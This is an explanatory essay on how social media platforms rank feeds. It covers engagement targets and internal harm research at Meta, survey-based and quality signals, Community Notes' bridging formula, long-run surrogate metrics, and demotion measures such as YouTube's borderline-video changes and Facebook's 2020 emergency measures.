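Short tests also make it easy to miss harm that builds up. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and researched virtual reality there, made this criticism in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, after testifying to a Senate subcommittee in 2025. He wrote that Meta splits product decisions into very small pieces and measures each one over a short period, mainly by its effect on engagement. If 20 changes each added 15 seconds of late-night use, none would look alarming in its own test, but together they would take five minutes of sleep.

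### Goals for time and habit

In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12%. He told the Los Angeles jury that Meta used to give teams such goals but had stopped because he no longer thought it was the best approach. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg replied that time was a "proxy" for whether people found the platform valuable, the Daily Journal reported.

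The milestones may have been forecasts rather than goals. That depends on whether teams would have been penalized for missing them, which the figures alone don't show. Sattizahn's account suggests that engagement remained a requirement in some form. He wrote that managers repeatedly told him to tie all his work to user engagement, and that a research director attributed this instruction to Zuckerberg. He heard the managers' demands directly, but his evidence about what Zuckerberg said is second-hand. His account and Zuckerberg's could both be largely true, since a company can stop setting targets for minutes and still reward teams for sessions or daily users.

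Other companies had similar aims. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, includes quotations from internal documents. YouTube staff wrote of a "focus on making YouTube a daily habit", and TikTok staff wrote that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental effects". The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these few words from longer documents. A daily habit can be harmless, and a correlation doesn't show that TikTok caused the effects. But the quotations do show that YouTube treated habit as an aim and that people at TikTok had connected compulsive use with poor mental health.

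The brief quotes Meta researchers as saying, "IG is a drug… We're basically pushers." The remark shows how some employees felt, but the company's own studies are better evidence of what it knew.

### Notifications and lost sleep

Meta's staff understood how notifications affected its metrics. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from the New Mexico case, describes a May 2020 presentation about teenagers on Instagram. One slide had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Elsewhere in the presentation, staff wrote that approval and acceptance were "huge rewards for teens" and that notifications, comments and likes kept them coming back.

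The slide means that a team proposing to send fewer notifications could expect to lose sessions and time spent, and would have to justify the loss. It does not prove that anyone refused to reduce notifications. Damon McCoy, an expert witness, testified that people inside Meta regarded low-value notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs". A dark pattern is a design that steers people into something they would not otherwise choose.

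In an August 2022 presentation titled "Late Night Use", Meta staff estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it late at night, at hours likely to displace sleep for most people. If the 7.4% share held among the roughly 195,000 teenagers in New Mexico who used Instagram each month in early 2024, about 14,000 of them were using it at those hours. According to a June 2023 presentation, the youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives.

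The study did not establish that Instagram kept these teenagers awake, since some may have opened it because they couldn't sleep. To find out, Meta could have switched off late notifications for a random half of its teenage users and, within days, used its logs to compare how many in each half were still scrolling at 2 a.m.

The size of the problem also depends on how researchers define it. The plaintiffs allege that Meta found "mild" problematic use in 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems in 3.1%, but published only the second figure, as an upper limit on problematic use. Their lawyer Previn Warren called this a lie, according to The Markup (2026). Meta answered that the lawsuits oversimplify young people's mental health. Readers of the published figure could not have known how many people had milder problems, though there is a case for reserving the term for severe ones, because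 a mild problem may be no worse than losing track of time. According to the plaintiffs, Zuckerberg pointed out that 3% of billions of users would still be millions of people.

### When research becomes evidence

A company that documents a harm and does not fix it creates evidence for anyone who later sues. In the school districts' case, the federal judge ruled that the companies owed the districts a duty of care. She cited the companies' "concrete and particularized awareness" of potential and actual harms as a reason the duty would not extend too far. Internal research is an obvious way to prove such awareness, and the New Mexico judge similarly relied on Meta's slides.

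The company can reduce this risk by fixing the harm or by avoiding learning about it. Avoiding the knowledge still carries some risk, because the duty may extend to harm that a company should reasonably have expected. But it costs less in the short run and lets executives avoid an awkward launch review.

In September 2021, while newspapers were reporting on the documents Haugen had leaked, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms to its users (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*). In extracts that 9to5Mac reproduced, he contrasted Meta with Apple, which he thought had largely escaped criticism. He wrote that Meta reported more child sexual abuse material, which "makes it seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms."

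Zuckerberg had a point about reporting, since a company that searches harder for harm will find more of it and look worse. Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* described the same incentive that autumn as "no more negative studies, no more negative headlines!" Instagram's head of policy, Karina Newton, said publicly that the company stood by its research. Meta also continued some research on harm, and staff presented "Late Night Use" eleven months after the email.

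According to Sattizahn, lawyers gained more control over research. He wrote that on sensitive subjects they reviewed every stage, from the design of a study to the list of colleagues who could read the results. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge. He said lawyers edited the results of almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Because product teams can't act on findings they never receive, this control would affect product decisions even if no lawyer attended a launch review.

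Meta denied that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said they never edited results. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, said the whistleblowers' examples had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She added that privacy law required Meta to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

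Sattizahn replied that he and his fellow whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies themselves, and that a mother had consented to the interview whose data Meta deleted. The number of studies does not show what, if anything, lawyers removed from them. Six current and former researchers gave sworn declarations and supplied thousands of pages of documents, so their account is hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance. But much of it concerns virtual reality, which makes it weaker evidence about research on the main feeds.

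Meta's handling of Project Mercury, its 2020 study of people who quit Facebook for a week, gives the whistleblowers some support. Meta called off further work instead of publishing the unfavourable findings, according to a court filing that Carrier Management (2025) describes. If the method was flawed, as Meta says, a better study would have been the natural next step.

In one of Sattizahn's examples, a study found that virtual reality caused some users, particularly women, emotional and psychological harm. A company lawyer then told him to remove every question about emotion or psychological well-being from his surveys. When he objected, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." Without those questions, tests of a remedy could still measure any loss of engagement, but not whether users felt better.

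## What can be measured instead of engagement?

Most replacements for engagement depend on information that an app does not collect by default. A company can ask users about particular posts, pay people to rate the quality of posts, or look for posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. It can also look for early signs of whether a change will leave users better off, or at least still using the app, a year later. Large platforms already use several of these signals alongside engagement, so the practical questions are how much weight the signals get and whether a company would keep one that reduced visits.

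Much of what outsiders know about these signals comes from a one-day workshop. Eighteen people, including staff from seven platforms, discussed a set of propositions about ranking, and Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, then set out the public evidence for them. They had no formal grading scale, but the support varies a good deal:

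| Proposition | Support |
|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement increases time spent and retention | Strong, though most public experiments measured time |
| Giving weight to quality often increases long-run retention | Long tests at Facebook and YouTube |
| Posts that appeal to different groups are often of higher quality | Internal studies at Facebook and Twitter |
| Survey answers about a post tend to match its quality | Tests at Facebook |
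| Using those answers in ranking helps retention | Private reports from platforms; no clear public evidence in 2024 |
| Ranking changes seldom shift wellbeing or polarisation measurably | Several large experiments, mostly at Meta |
| Explaining recommendations increases retention | No strong evidence |

Platform staff know about many unpublished tests, but readers have to take their word for the results.

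The paper also distinguishes four places where a company can use a measure: its overall goals, holdout comparisons over 6 to 12 months, launch tests of one or two weeks, and the value model. A survey measure used only in the value model may not last long if launch tests still favor changes that increase clicks.

### Turning a few answers into a ranking signal

Bill Ready, the chief executive of Pinterest, compares some engaging content to a "car crash we can't look away from", as quoted in Social Media Today. People who look at a crash might say afterwards that they don't want to see another. Platforms can use item-level surveys to ask users that kind of question about a specific post or video, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already doing so.

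The company first chooses views at random to ask about in a survey, ideally including videos that people skipped. A small share of users produce most likes and comments, so random sampling helps reach people who rarely do either. The survey is also harder to manipulate, because creators can ask their followers for likes but can't choose who gets surveyed.

Most people ignore survey questions, and those who answer differ from those who don't, so the company has to correct for who responded. Suppose it surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users about a video. Of the heavy users, 200 answer and 140 say it was worth their time. Of the light users, 50 answer and 20 say so. The raw approval rate is 160 out of 250, or 64%. But each heavy user who answered represents 5 people and each light user represents 20, so the corrected rate is (140 × 5 + 20 × 20) ÷ 2,000, or 55%. This method corrects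 only for differences the company can observe. If the light users who ignored the survey disliked the video more than those who answered, 55% is still too high.

Next, engineers train a model on signals the company already has to predict the answer any user would give about any video. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such a model would be a poor guide to what one person thinks of one video, but even weak predictions can improve a feed that chooses from thousands of videos.

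Finally, the value model adds the predicted chance of a good survey answer to the engagement score, with its own weight. Suppose video A has an engagement score of 0.50 and a 30% chance of a good survey answer, while video B has 0.42 and 70%. With a survey weight of 0.1, A leads 0.53 to 0.49. With a weight of 0.3, B leads 0.63 to 0.59. The company still has to choose the weight, which determines how much engagement it will give up for better ratings.

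### Two questions from Meta

In January 2026 Meta described a model that predicts whether a Facebook Reels video matches a viewer's interests. Each day Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers, reduce them to yes or no, and use them to train a small model that takes the main system's existing predictions as inputs. The final ranking modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses the model earlier, when it selects which videos to consider.

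Meta previously used simpler rules to guess people's interests. When those rules identified a video as a good match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches are still wrong. It also found 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45.4%.

In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Integrity violations fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. Better ratings are to be expected, since engineers trained the model on the same question. The gain in engagement is more striking, at hundreds of times the overall gain TikTok reported for its new way of finding videos. However, Meta does not explain which actions or users the 5.2% covers, so the two figures may not be comparable.

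Other researchers at Meta looked for a question that would predict whether people come back. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper, compared three surveys of people watching recommended videos in 18 countries. They had a model that used people's past behaviour to predict who would return the next day, and they measured how much each survey improved it:

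| What the survey asked | Answers | Accuracy of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | – | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for people with little recorded activity.

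Asking people whether they will return may not measure what a video is worth to them, though it is a sensible way to predict their return. Someone who checks the app compulsively could truthfully answer "very likely" and wish they didn't keep coming back. The answer may also depend more on the person than on the video. Bakhshi and colleagues controlled for 28 days of past activity, but this helps less with new or occasional users, because the company knows little about their habits.

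The researchers then trained a model on the answers, leaving out neutral ones, and used its predictions to adjust the platform's ranking scores. A video got a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76. It got a demotion if the chance was below 0.38, with larger demotions for lower chances. Between those limits, its score stayed the same. For example, if the boost were 0.05 and the demotion were half the distance below 0.38, a video with a score of 0.60 would rise to 0.65 at a predicted chance of 0.80 and fall to 0.51 at 0.20. Meta set the limits so that about 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would match people's answers, which means it required less certainty for demotions.

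In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), or about three extra sessions in every 10,000. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reports of content fell by 1.36%. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that a two-week test cannot establish longer-run value to users.

The question about interests did not help predict who would return, but Meta says its interest model improved retention on Reels. These results can both be true, because one answer about one video is weak evidence of what someone will do the next day, while a change in ranking affects every video that person sees.

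### Valued watch time

YouTube uses surveys to correct its existing measure, watch time. It asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts the ratings that everyone else would give, and YouTube checks these predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

Suppose 100 people each watch ten minutes of a celebrity argument, and 30 of them would give it at least four stars. Another 100 each watch a six-minute repair tutorial, and 80 of them would rate it that highly. The argument has more watch time, with 1,000 minutes to the tutorial's 600. But the tutorial has more valued watch time, which counts only the minutes watched by people who would give the video at least four stars, with 480 minutes to 300.

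YouTube says on its help page that its recommendation system has two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to satisfy them over the long term. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a healthier internet, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. YouTube does survey viewers, but how much the surveys matter depends on how much weight the system gives to the ratings it predicts from them. YouTube says that it has no set formula and that the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer, so outsiders have little to check.

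### Problems with asking people

Survey answers are scarce, and they also depend on the wording of the question. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on ranking with survey answers, acknowledges the scarcity but treats the answers as a direct reflection of true satisfaction. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. "Worth your time" proved a low bar, and most answers on five-point scales were 4 or 5. This may be why YouTube once offered the choices "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

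Companies can exploit this sensitivity by trying different wordings until they find a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial demotion, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may be a good way to reduce misinformation without having to decide what is true. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly on whether people would find them worth their time reduced views of misinformation on Facebook by 12%. But when a company chooses a question because its answers correlate with misinformation, those answers are not independent evidence of what users value.

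People also disagree about what is good, and an average can hide serious harm to a few of them. A diet video that 98 viewers find worth their time will get an excellent average rating even if it makes two others ill. Engineers can instead design for the people most at risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce how much "unhealthy" content the most exposed 5% of users watched, rather than the average amount watched.

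Users are sometimes satisfied with content that is false. When YouTube began promoting videos that people would rate among the best they had recently watched, Arab News reported concerns that this could trap them in bubbles of misinformation. YouTube has since conceded that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

### Rating the quality of posts

A post's quality rating is the same for every viewer. YouTube has human evaluators judge, among other things, whether a video delivers on its promise and what reputation the speaker has, and it relies on experts such as doctors for health content. It trains models on these judgments to rate all other videos. YouTube promotes high-scoring news and information videos and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After these demotions began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching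 borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

Other ratings are simpler. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has used a website's traffic from elsewhere as a signal. Signals based on a page's history can be harder to fake than signals based on its text. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of the most popular pages for groups such as African Americans and Christians. These pages mainly reposted other people's most engaging material. Each post might look good on its own, but an originality score would reveal the pattern of reposting.

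Companies disagree about whether poor content is more engaging. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked it. YouTube says it has found no such pattern on average, and notes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. But YouTube demotes flat-earth videos, which partly explains their low views.

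Studying only the posts that a feed displays can make quality and engagement look negatively related when they are unrelated. Suppose there are equal numbers of posts that are engaging and good, engaging and poor, dull and good, and dull and poor. If the feed shows everything except the posts that are both dull and poor, all the poor posts that users see are engaging, but only half the good ones are. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, although workshop participants thought that the negative relationship was often real, and strongest for political and health content.

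The main objection to quality ratings is that somebody has to decide what counts as quality. People broadly agree that pages stuffed with ads are low quality, but they agree much less about which political videos are misleading. A model trained on a few evaluators' judgments spreads their mistakes to every user.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Diverse engagement avoids some of that difficulty, because nobody at the company has to judge the content. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if it wins approval from raters who usually disagree. The central idea is a formula for predicting each rating:

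predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without anyone labeling the raters as left-wing or right-wing. People who regularly disagree end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. If a note appeals to only one side, the formula attributes that appeal to the note's slant, and X judges the note by the helpfulness that remains.

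Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes, 80 of them with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 with a viewpoint of +1. The overall average rating is 0.5:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from the 80 | 95% | 70% |
| Approval from the 20 | 10% | 70% |
| Approval from all 100 | 78% | 70% |
| Slant | −0.425 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.025 | 0.2 |

Note A wins a simple vote, because the larger group likes it. Note B wins in the formula, because it appeals to both. (The actual system adds some penalties that keep the estimates from becoming extreme, which this example omits.)

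Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated notes chosen this way as more helpful, and that the notes did better at correcting false information. Facebook similarly found in a 2020 study that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful and helpful than those that appealed to one side.

The method can also hide accurate corrections. If a politician's supporters refuse to accept note A, X will not show it, even if it is accurate. A group of raters could cheat by voting with their opponents for a while and then approving their own side's notes. A single scale of viewpoints also fits poorly in a country where people divide over language, religion and region in different ways.

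There is less evidence about ranking a whole feed by diverse engagement. One of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. On its own, this ranking had no statistically significant effect on polarisation, and people shown it spent less time on X. This is only weak evidence against diverse engagement, because the ranking used a model's predictions of what people would approve of rather than their actual approval.

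Two other rankings in the same experiment did reduce polarisation significantly. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, demoted insults and moral outrage, and reduced the polarisation index by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added articles from credible news sources and reduced the index by 0.044. But the extra news was also one of the changes that worsened people's experiences, by 0.068 standard deviations, so a company's decision to launch that ranking would depend on whether it judged the ranking by polarisation or by users' experiences.

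### When a short test can stand in for a long one

The effects that matter most may take months to appear, but launch tests usually last a week or two, so companies rely on short-run measures as stand-ins. A short-run measure is a safe substitute if the change affects the long-run outcome only by moving that measure. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition of this kind for medical trials in 1989. In a simple form:

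long-run effect = b × short-run effect + d

A short-run measure works as a substitute if a change to the system affects the long-run outcome only through that measure, and if a one-unit rise in the measure changes the outcome by the same amount as in the data the company used to estimate the relationship.

Suppose every 1% increase in watch time normally leads to 0.5% more users a year later. A ranking that favours sensational headlines raises watch time by 0.4%, so analysts forecast 0.2% more users. But the headlines also make people trust the site less, which drives away 0.6% of users. The site ends up with 0.4% fewer users, although analysts who tested only watch time would have approved the change.

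Both Facebook and YouTube have seen results reverse over time:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality ratings from some users' ranking | About 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | 0.5% more watch time after two and a half months |

The early results would have led each company to the wrong decision, even if it cared only about growth. Engineers can improve the forecast by combining several short-run measures, such as watch time, complaints and survey answers, because together they cover more of the effects.

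Estimating b is also hard. People who watch more videos come back more often, but partly because they already liked the service, so b will look larger than it is. Experiments avoid this bias, but a company would need many large, long ones to find the best weights. Cunningham thinks executives would accept a substantial short-term loss of daily users if someone could show with confidence that more would stay in the long run. If he is right, the obstacle is often a lack of convincing evidence that more users would stay.

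A company could measure wellbeing directly instead of relying on proxies, but a survey can easily miss a small benefit, as Instagram's test of hidden like counts showed. Broad measures of wellbeing and attitudes typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Facebook had presented meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a way to improve wellbeing, but when it surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, it found no difference in wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a holdout group kept off it for six months.

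### Long-term user value

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that platforms should aim for long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match what people want when they reflect and look ahead. Sixteen experts wrote it through the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre. They oppose simply replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones and do not think platforms need to give up engagement signals altogether.

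They argue that some signals are much better than others. Saving an article usually takes more thought than liking it, and a survey answer is easier to interpret than a pause while scrolling. They would give more weight to signals that are deliberate, take effort, state a preference openly and have a clear meaning. They note that a long comment takes effort but may be an impulsive rant, so these qualities do not always go together.

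Moehring and colleagues leave each platform to choose its own measure of long-term value. This makes sense for services as different as Spotify and Reddit, but it also lets a company choose something close to what it already uses. They themselves list daily use as a possible measure and long-term retention as a clear signal.

Whether retention is a good enough metric depends on why people return. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of both the workshop paper and *Better Feeds*, told Tech Policy Press there is a good argument that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. This seems right for most products, but people also return to habits they regret. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never existed. Some of those people presumably still used the apps every day because their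 friends did.

Surveys can separate these cases only if companies use the answers even when retention falls. Facebook once trained a model to demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world". In an internal summary reviewed by The New York Times, staff wrote that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," meaning people opened the app less often (*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, 2020). The team then tried a different approach.

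That makes the successes at Meta harder to interpret. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention but others were not. If companies mostly adopt and publish the models associated with retention, outsiders will see surveys that please users and increase visits, and may conclude that the two goals rarely conflict. The published results show that a company can make some corrections without hurting its business, which is a good reason to adopt them. But the results are poor evidence of how many other useful signals companies tried and dropped.

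Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms publish how they measure long-term value, which signals get the most weight, and which metrics they use to judge their ranking teams. Platforms would also run holdouts of at least 12 months and publish the results, subject to an independent audit. Children would get a feed designed for long-term value by default.

Public authorities could also check a platform's claims by surveying its users, which requires no access to company data. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online. A regulator could ask users of every major platform the same questions, including whether they regret the time they spend there, and companies could not drop that question if the answers were bad for business.

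## How is a live ranking system changed, and what goes wrong?

After a company chooses a better signal, its engineers have to build it into a system that hundreds of millions of people already use. They usually test the change on old data, then on a small sample of users, then on larger shares, while keeping a way to undo it. These tests catch crashes and sudden drops in use quite reliably, but they are worse at catching harm that builds slowly, harm to a small minority, and changes in what people post, which are often the reasons for correcting the metric.

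### From old data to a full launch

In an offline test, engineers run a new model on recorded visits and check its predictions against what happened. Meta checked its model of viewers' interests against survey answers in this way. But the records cover only what the old ranking displayed. If a new ranking would keep 28 of the posts on a screen and replace 7, engineers can't tell from the records how the user would have reacted to the 7 replacements, which are the purpose of the change.

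A small A/B test does show people the new posts, but it misses how writers will respond to the change, because most of their readers are outside the test. Suppose a change cuts replies by 30% among the 1% of users who get it. A writer whose readers are a cross-section of users loses only 0.3% of her replies and doesn't notice. After a full launch she loses 30%, and she may post less or write differently. Similarly, Cunningham thinks that, because of network effects, engagement ranking has a larger effect on use than experiments show.

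Short tests also screen out changes whose benefits take time to appear. YouTube's switch to watch time immediately cut views by 20%, so a two-week test with a guardrail on views would have blocked it.

If the test goes well, the company extends the change in stages, perhaps from 1% of users to 10%, 50% and then everyone, pausing to look for faults. Writers start to adapt during the rollout, but by the end no comparison group remains unless the company has kept some users on the old system as a holdout. Twitter kept 1% of users on a chronological feed after it introduced ranking in 2016. Comparing such a group with other users can reveal slow effects on readers, but not what Twitter would be like without ranking, because people in the holdout still read posts by people who write for the ranked feed.

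Engineers can roll back a change in minutes by restoring the old settings, but its effects on the data are harder to undo. The models have trained on how users behaved under the new ranking, and users may have followed accounts they found through it, as people did in the 2023 experiment on X.

### Weights, labels and demotions

How hard a correction is to launch, and to undo, depends on which part of the system it alters:

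| Change | What engineers need | What it leaves alone at first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A new number in a settings file | Every trained model |
| Label | New data and a newly trained model | The weights on other predictions |
| Demotion | A classifier, a threshold and a penalty | Posts below the threshold |

A new weight takes effect at the next request, so Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions could have changed feeds immediately. The models' forecasts stay the same until they retrain on what people do in the reordered feed, so the effect may be different in the tenth week than in the first. A new label takes longer to introduce, particularly if it depends on survey answers.

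Both kinds of change depend on users continuing to mean the same thing by a behaviour. In 2020 Twitter stopped people from liking, replying to or retweeting some of Donald Trump's tweets, but still let them retweet with a comment, which most people had done to express disagreement. His supporters quickly began retweeting with comments to show approval, according to a draft memo by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023), which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

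Demotion raises a different problem, which is how sure the classifier must be. Suppose a classifier examines 2,500 posts that would each get 100 views. It is 90% confident that 100 of them are hate speech, 60% confident about another 400, and 10% confident about the other 2,000. If those confidence levels are accurate, 530 of the posts are hateful. Suppose also that a post demoted by 50% loses half its views:

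| Rule | Hateful views prevented | Harmless views lost |
|---|---|---|
| Halve posts above 70% confidence | 4,500 (8%) | 500 (0.3%) |
| Halve posts above 50% confidence | 16,500 (31%) | 8,500 (4%) |
| Demote each post by the classifier's confidence | 24,500 (46%) | 28,500 (14%) |

The last rule, proportional demotion, prevents the most harm, but more than half the views it removes belong to harmless posts. Facebook used versions of all three rules around the 2020 election. Jackson, who helped write the committee memo, reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (2024) that internal messages described proportional demotion as highly effective. But to reach most of the posts that violated its content policies, the company had to act on low-confidence predictions, and executives hesitated before agreeing.

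### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and less harmful misinformation, such as claims that the earth is flat. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. People could still find the affected videos by searching, and subscribers might still see them recommended.

According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, outside evaluators gave up to nine opinions on each video in a sample, and models trained on those opinions reviewed hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. YouTube made more than 30 changes in 2019. It based its reported 70% fall in watch time on a four-week average from that autumn.

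Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked YouTube's claim from outside the company. Every day for over a year, they collected the recommendations that a logged-out visitor would get after watching the newest video on each of about 1,000 news and information channels. They ran more than 8 million recommendations through a classifier for conspiracy theories. By their estimate, conspiracy videos fell from almost 10% of recommendations in late 2018 to 3% around the start of June 2019, which broadly supports the claim.

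When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations that followed popular videos, they found that conspiracy recommendations rebounded after May 2019. By early 2020, these were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced the change. The visitor had no viewing history, and 22% of the videos the classifier flagged were not conspiratorial, so neither this figure nor the earlier one describes a typical user's feed. But anyone who stopped measuring in June 2019 would have missed the rebound. Faddoul and colleagues also found few videos on the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, while other conspiracy theories kept appearing. They suspect that YouTube scrutinised the well-publicised subjects more closely.

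Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, looked for effects on other platforms. In the months after the announcement, people on both Twitter and Reddit gradually shared fewer links to conspiracy videos and to videos from politically extreme channels. But Reddit users shared more videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories. Those channels may have moved to milder videos that escaped demotion, or their audiences may have looked for them elsewhere. Links to mainstream news videos also became more common, so part of the rise may have been unrelated to YouTube's change.

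Demotion also has little effect on viewers who don't rely on recommendations. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes 2023 research in which subscriptions and links from other sites were the main routes to extreme videos, and people who already had high levels of gender or racial resentment did most of the viewing. YouTube's 70% figure excludes both routes, so the demotion may well have protected casual viewers while barely affecting the most committed ones.

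### Facebook's penalty near the line

Facebook announced a similar penalty in 2018 for posts that come close to breaking its rules. Zuckerberg's reason was that such posts attract more engagement, so the penalty has to outweigh the extra engagement to give people a reason to write differently. If such a post scores 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one, a 20% penalty still leaves it ahead, at 1.2 times the ordinary score. The penalty would have to be more than a third to rank it below the ordinary post.

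Facebook has said little about how much its demotions reduce views, but a failure in its system allows a rough estimate. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) reports that the system had stopped properly demoting posts by people who repeatedly shared misinformation, and that views of those posts rose by as much as 30%. A 30% rise would mean that demotion normally removed about 23% of the views these posts would otherwise get if it had failed completely, and more if it had failed only partly.

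The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years. The surge then subsided and flared up repeatedly, and the engineers didn't find the cause until March 2022. They estimated that the failure had exposed up to half of all feed views to potential harm. Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, described five "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" and said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on them. An overall metric can rise only slightly even when it rises sharply for a few accounts. A team that relies on demotion therefore needs to keep checking that the posts it flags are losing views, as well as watching the totals.

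### The emergency measures of 2020

Before the 2020 US election Facebook prepared 63 temporary changes, which staff called "break the glass" measures, to slow the spread of harmful posts. The committee memo gives dates for some of them:

| Measure | Introduced | After the election | After the Capitol attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion of probable hate speech and incitement | 20–29 October | Ended 3 December | Restored, then ended 25 January |
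| Halving the reach of probable hate speech | 5 November, at 50% confidence | Threshold raised to 70% on 9 December | 50% again on 6 January; modified and kept on 25 January |
| Promoting reliable news sources and demoting poor ones | 7 November | Ended 10 December | Restored 13 January, ended 16 February |
| Limiting invitations to groups | Mid-October | Ended 16 December | Restored, then ended again |
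| Not recommending political groups | 20 October | Kept | Kept |

Facebook introduced several of these measures in steps. It launched proportional demotion of hate speech at 25%, raised it to 50% two days later and reached 100% after eight days. In December it removed the news measure in similar steps.

According to the memo, Facebook ended at least 34 measures after 8 December. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), based on an internal spreadsheet, put the number at up to 22. The memo's dates show that several of Facebook's most powerful measures had been running in October and November, and that Facebook restored them in January. This qualifies a claim in Fortune (2021) that leaked documents suggest Facebook held back its most powerful measures until after the violence began.

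In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, explained that the measures were for spikes in activity that might overwhelm the usual systems, and that Facebook turned some off gradually as warning signs returned to earlier levels. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company handled one part of its election plan. He added that Facebook's earlier removal of downstream MSI from political posts was still in effect.

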